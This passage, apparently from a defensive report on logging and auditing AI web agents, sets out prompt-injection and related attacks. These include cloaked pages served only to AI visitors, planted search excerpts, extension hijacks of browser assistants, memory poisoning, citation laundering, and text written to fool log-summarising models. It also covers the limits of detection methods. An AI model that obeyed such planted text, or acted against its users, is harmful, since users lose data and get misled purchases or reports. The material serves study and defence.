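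Malicious cloaking could be more common than this suggests. The sweep covered popular sites in a single week of October 2026, and a site set up for an attack is more likely to be obscure.

Missing content is harder to spot on a page than an added instruction. A shop could leave a safety recall out of the copy it sends to agents, and the snapshot would look normal. In one experiment, six open models answered questions from pages that sites had shortened for AI visitors. Their answers differed materially from those based on the browser's copy. The share of pages with such differences was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than when both copies came from a browser.

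A company can check for both kinds of cloaking by fetching each page from a second network identity. It already has the agent's copy in its log, so it needs only browser copies from about the same time. This would even catch text that a site reserves for an AI company's verified network addresses, which PARALLAX mostly cannot detect because it only imitates the agents. The check has several costs:

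- One browser copy is not enough. When the team compared pages with a single copy and kept false alarms equally low, the share of planted changes they found fell from 97% to 77%.
- The second visitor has to be a full browser, because about a tenth of sites refused a simpler program that used Chrome's name.
- Most differences are harmless. The ChatGPT-User name drew altered pages on about 216 sites, and reviewers would have to sort through these to find the few written for AI.

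The comparison also misses changes to images, and it cannot cover pages behind a login unless the second browser logs in as the user.

Pages that change after the visit are easier to deal with, because the snapshot preserves what the agent read. It also keeps a reviewer from blaming a page that was clean when the agent visited but had hostile text added later. Luo and colleagues point out that a reader who cannot open a citation cannot tell whether the agent invented it, the owner deleted the page, or the site sent the agent a different page. A log entry with a snapshot shows that the agent did not invent the citation.

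The snapshot may not persuade the site's owner, though. A hash chain can show that nobody has altered the log since a certain date, but not that the site sent the page. An ordinary secure connection leaves no signature on the page that an outsider could check later. The harness could ask a public archive to save a copy during the run, but the archive might receive a different version, and the request would reveal to the archive what the user was researching.

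### Influence from outside the logged pages

A research agent can pick up planted text without opening a page. In the main WARP experiment, the planted words were in the short excerpt that accompanies a search result. A log of fetched pages would contain nothing from the attacker, even though the agent's report might name the restaurant the attacker invented. The harness can easily fix this by saving the whole search response.

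Browser extensions are a harder problem. Forever Security, a browser security company, demonstrated an attack it calls BragJack on the AI assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension for Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), each assistant takes commands from one trusted web page, which normally belongs to the assistant's maker. A malicious extension could insert its own code into that page and send commands as if it were the company. It could control the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could read the user's files and switch on the camera and microphone.

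BragJack works only if the user has already installed the malicious extension, and the researchers demonstrated it but did not find it in real attacks. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge one in July. A source log might list every page the agent opened and still not reveal such an attack, because none of those pages would contain it. The command came through the channel that the assistant trusts most, so a reviewer would probably take it for the user's own request.

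Other extension flaws could falsify the record of what the user did. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in Claude for Chrome, which did not check whether a click came from the user. Another extension could forge a click and start a built-in task that read the user's email, documents or calendar. A log would then show a request that the user never made.

An extension could also approve an agent's prompts in the user's place, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* shows that the extension could cause damage on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same weakness. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension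 Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) describes another flaw, found by LayerX, that would let an attacker take files and emails and erase evidence.

A wider log would record which extensions were installed, where each command came from and who approved it. Much of this has to be recorded inside the browser. In Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025), two researchers from Grip Security warn that security software on the computer and the network can't see what happens there. The log would also record far more of the user's private browsing. If an extension can pass itself off as the company's page, the log will list its commands as coming from that page. An employer can limit the risk by allowing only approved extensions, although attackers sometimes use a later update to make an extension malicious.

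### Memory, sub-agents and search providers

An agent that keeps notes between runs can carry an attack from one run to the next. Suppose the water filter agent saves a note that owners are happiest with the brand praised on page 23. Three months later, the user asks for a filter for a second home. The agent reads its note, visits a few shops and orders that brand. The log of this second run is complete but contains no page from the attacker. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack mentioned by Luo and colleagues, targets an agent's memory and knowledge base.

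An auditor can trace the order back to page 23 if the harness linked the note to its source. Linking is simple when a note is copied from one page, but agents also merge and rewrite their notes, and after a few rounds a single sentence may depend on dozens of pages.

Another difficulty is how long to keep snapshots. If the company deletes them after six months but keeps notes indefinitely, some notes will remain after the evidence for them is gone. The company could keep each snapshot for as long as any note depends on it, but it would then store more private data for longer. It could instead delete the notes along with the snapshots, but the agent would then forget things the user wanted it to remember.

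Sub-agents raise a similar problem within a single run. If the main agent delegates the search to another company's agent, the main agent's harness records the answer but not the pages the other agent used. The operator can require a full trace from the other company, but a dishonest company could falsify the trace too.

A search provider can influence the agent by adding or replacing results. Luo and colleagues describe *Breadcrumbing*, a study in which a single planted page often had little effect because the agent kept searching and cross-checking. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add one result to every search. The log might contain all of those results, but they would look like any others. None of the 34 studies examined an attacker who controls the search service, the crawler or a sub-agent.

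The harness could send the same queries to a second search provider and compare the results. Even honest providers rank pages differently, so most differences would not indicate an attack, and someone would first have to measure how much the results normally vary, as PARALLAX does for pages. The comparison also makes searching more expensive and gives a second company the user's queries, which alone can reveal private information.

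### Planted pages with nothing visibly wrong

Even a log that contains the comment on page 23 word for word may not help, because the reviewer is no better than the agent at judging whether the comment is honest. Agenda seeding leaves equally ordinary pages in the log.

Checking each statement for accuracy is not enough either, because a page with no false claims can still lead an agent to a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues cite *Lazy Grounding*, which found that entirely true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

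Older snapshots may help the reviewer. If many runs have opened the same forum thread, the company can find out when the comment appeared and whether praise for the brand appeared in other threads that week. But this requires searching the logs of many users, which raises privacy concerns. A legitimate product launch can also produce a burst of praise, and a patient attacker can avoid one by spreading the comments over a year.

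Citations can make a planted page more convincing. In one of the WARP runs, Zhang and colleagues asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, and the report recommended an invented restaurant alongside real ones. It cited the Reddit thread where the recommendation appeared, so the citation was correct. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. A report may have dozens of citations, and few readers check any particular one. The accurate citations around a planted claim also make it look well researched.

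An automated citation check would pass this claim, because it tests only whether the cited page supports the claim. Improving the agent's citations would not help, and might make the report more persuasive.

A more useful display would show the evidence for each claim, for example that the only support for the recommended brand is one comment by an anonymous forum member. The harness can easily build most of this display from the log. However, the display would also warn readers about many honest claims, since the best evidence of how a filter performs after a year may well be one owner's comment.

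A company could instead require a second, unrelated source for every important claim. The report would then lose much of this first-hand experience, and an attacker could still plant the second source.

### Attack text in the review tools

The snapshot of page 17 preserves the injection as evidence, but the injection can still work on a model that reads the snapshot. A company with hundreds of thousands of log entries a day will probably use a language model to summarise them, and that model will read the same hidden instruction as the agent. An attacker could also write text for the summarising model to make it describe the page as harmless.

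Telling the model that the log is untrusted may not be enough. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Chen, Chen and Karray. Some sites publish a file for AI systems called llms.txt. On about 70 sites, this file included requests about how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. The team took 66 of these requests and wrote 118 questions whose answers the requests might change. Open models then answered each question with and without the request.

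The share of answers that followed the request rose by 6.9 percentage points when the request was present, and by 6.7 points when the system prompt also warned that retrieved content was untrusted. These were open requests from site owners to fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to a strong model that encounters a hostile command while summarising a log.

Limiting what the summarising model can do is safer. The company can give it no tools, show it one page at a time and let it fill in only a few fixed fields, such as whether the page contains an instruction. As with the yes-or-no replies in FIDES, the most page 17 could then do is cause a false answer in its own entry. But the model could no longer detect that five pages repeat the same story.

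Reviewers therefore need a way to find pages that does not depend on the model's verdict. The PARALLAX team used a small model to sort the text that only AI agents had received. It marked 177 sites as suspicious, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts, so the researchers read everything it had marked. They also read any passage that mentioned AI or sponsorship, whatever the model's verdict, so a person could still have seen an injection that fooled the model. This method adds more reading to a review queue that is already long.

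The snapshot viewer also needs protection. If it shows the page as a browser would, the page's images and links may contact the attacker's server and reveal that someone is investigating. Showing the snapshot as plain text prevents this, but then the reviewer can't see which words were hidden from visitors. A screenshot saved during the original run can show that safely.

### Evidence that arrives too late

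A reviewer who opens the log could recognise the attack on page 17 within a minute, but the agent sent the form seconds after reading the page.

The victim may have done nothing that would prompt them to check the log. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to make five AI browsers act against their users, who did not have to click anything.

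A late discovery helps more with some kinds of stolen data than with others, because a user can change a password or cancel a card but cannot easily change a home address.

To prevent harm, a check has to finish before the agent acts. A quick classifier can finish in time, though it will miss some attacks and block some legitimate actions. Slower checks usually delay the agent too much. The full PARALLAX comparison makes 18 requests and takes about a minute per page, so running it after each of 40 pages would add about 40 minutes. The harness could run it only before risky actions, but by then the agent may have read many pages, any of which could have prompted the action.

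Delaying a research report for review gives the slower checks time to finish. The delay will not help if the comment on page 23 passes every check and the user discovers the problem only after months of using a poor filter.

By then, the report may also have spread. Luo and colleagues warn that once someone publishes an agent's report, other agents can find it and use it as a source. If the forum then deletes the comment on page 23, the report still contains the comment's claim, and an agent that reads the report will log it as an ordinary article with citations. The company can use its log to find and correct its own reports that relied on the comment, but it cannot correct copies on other people's sites.
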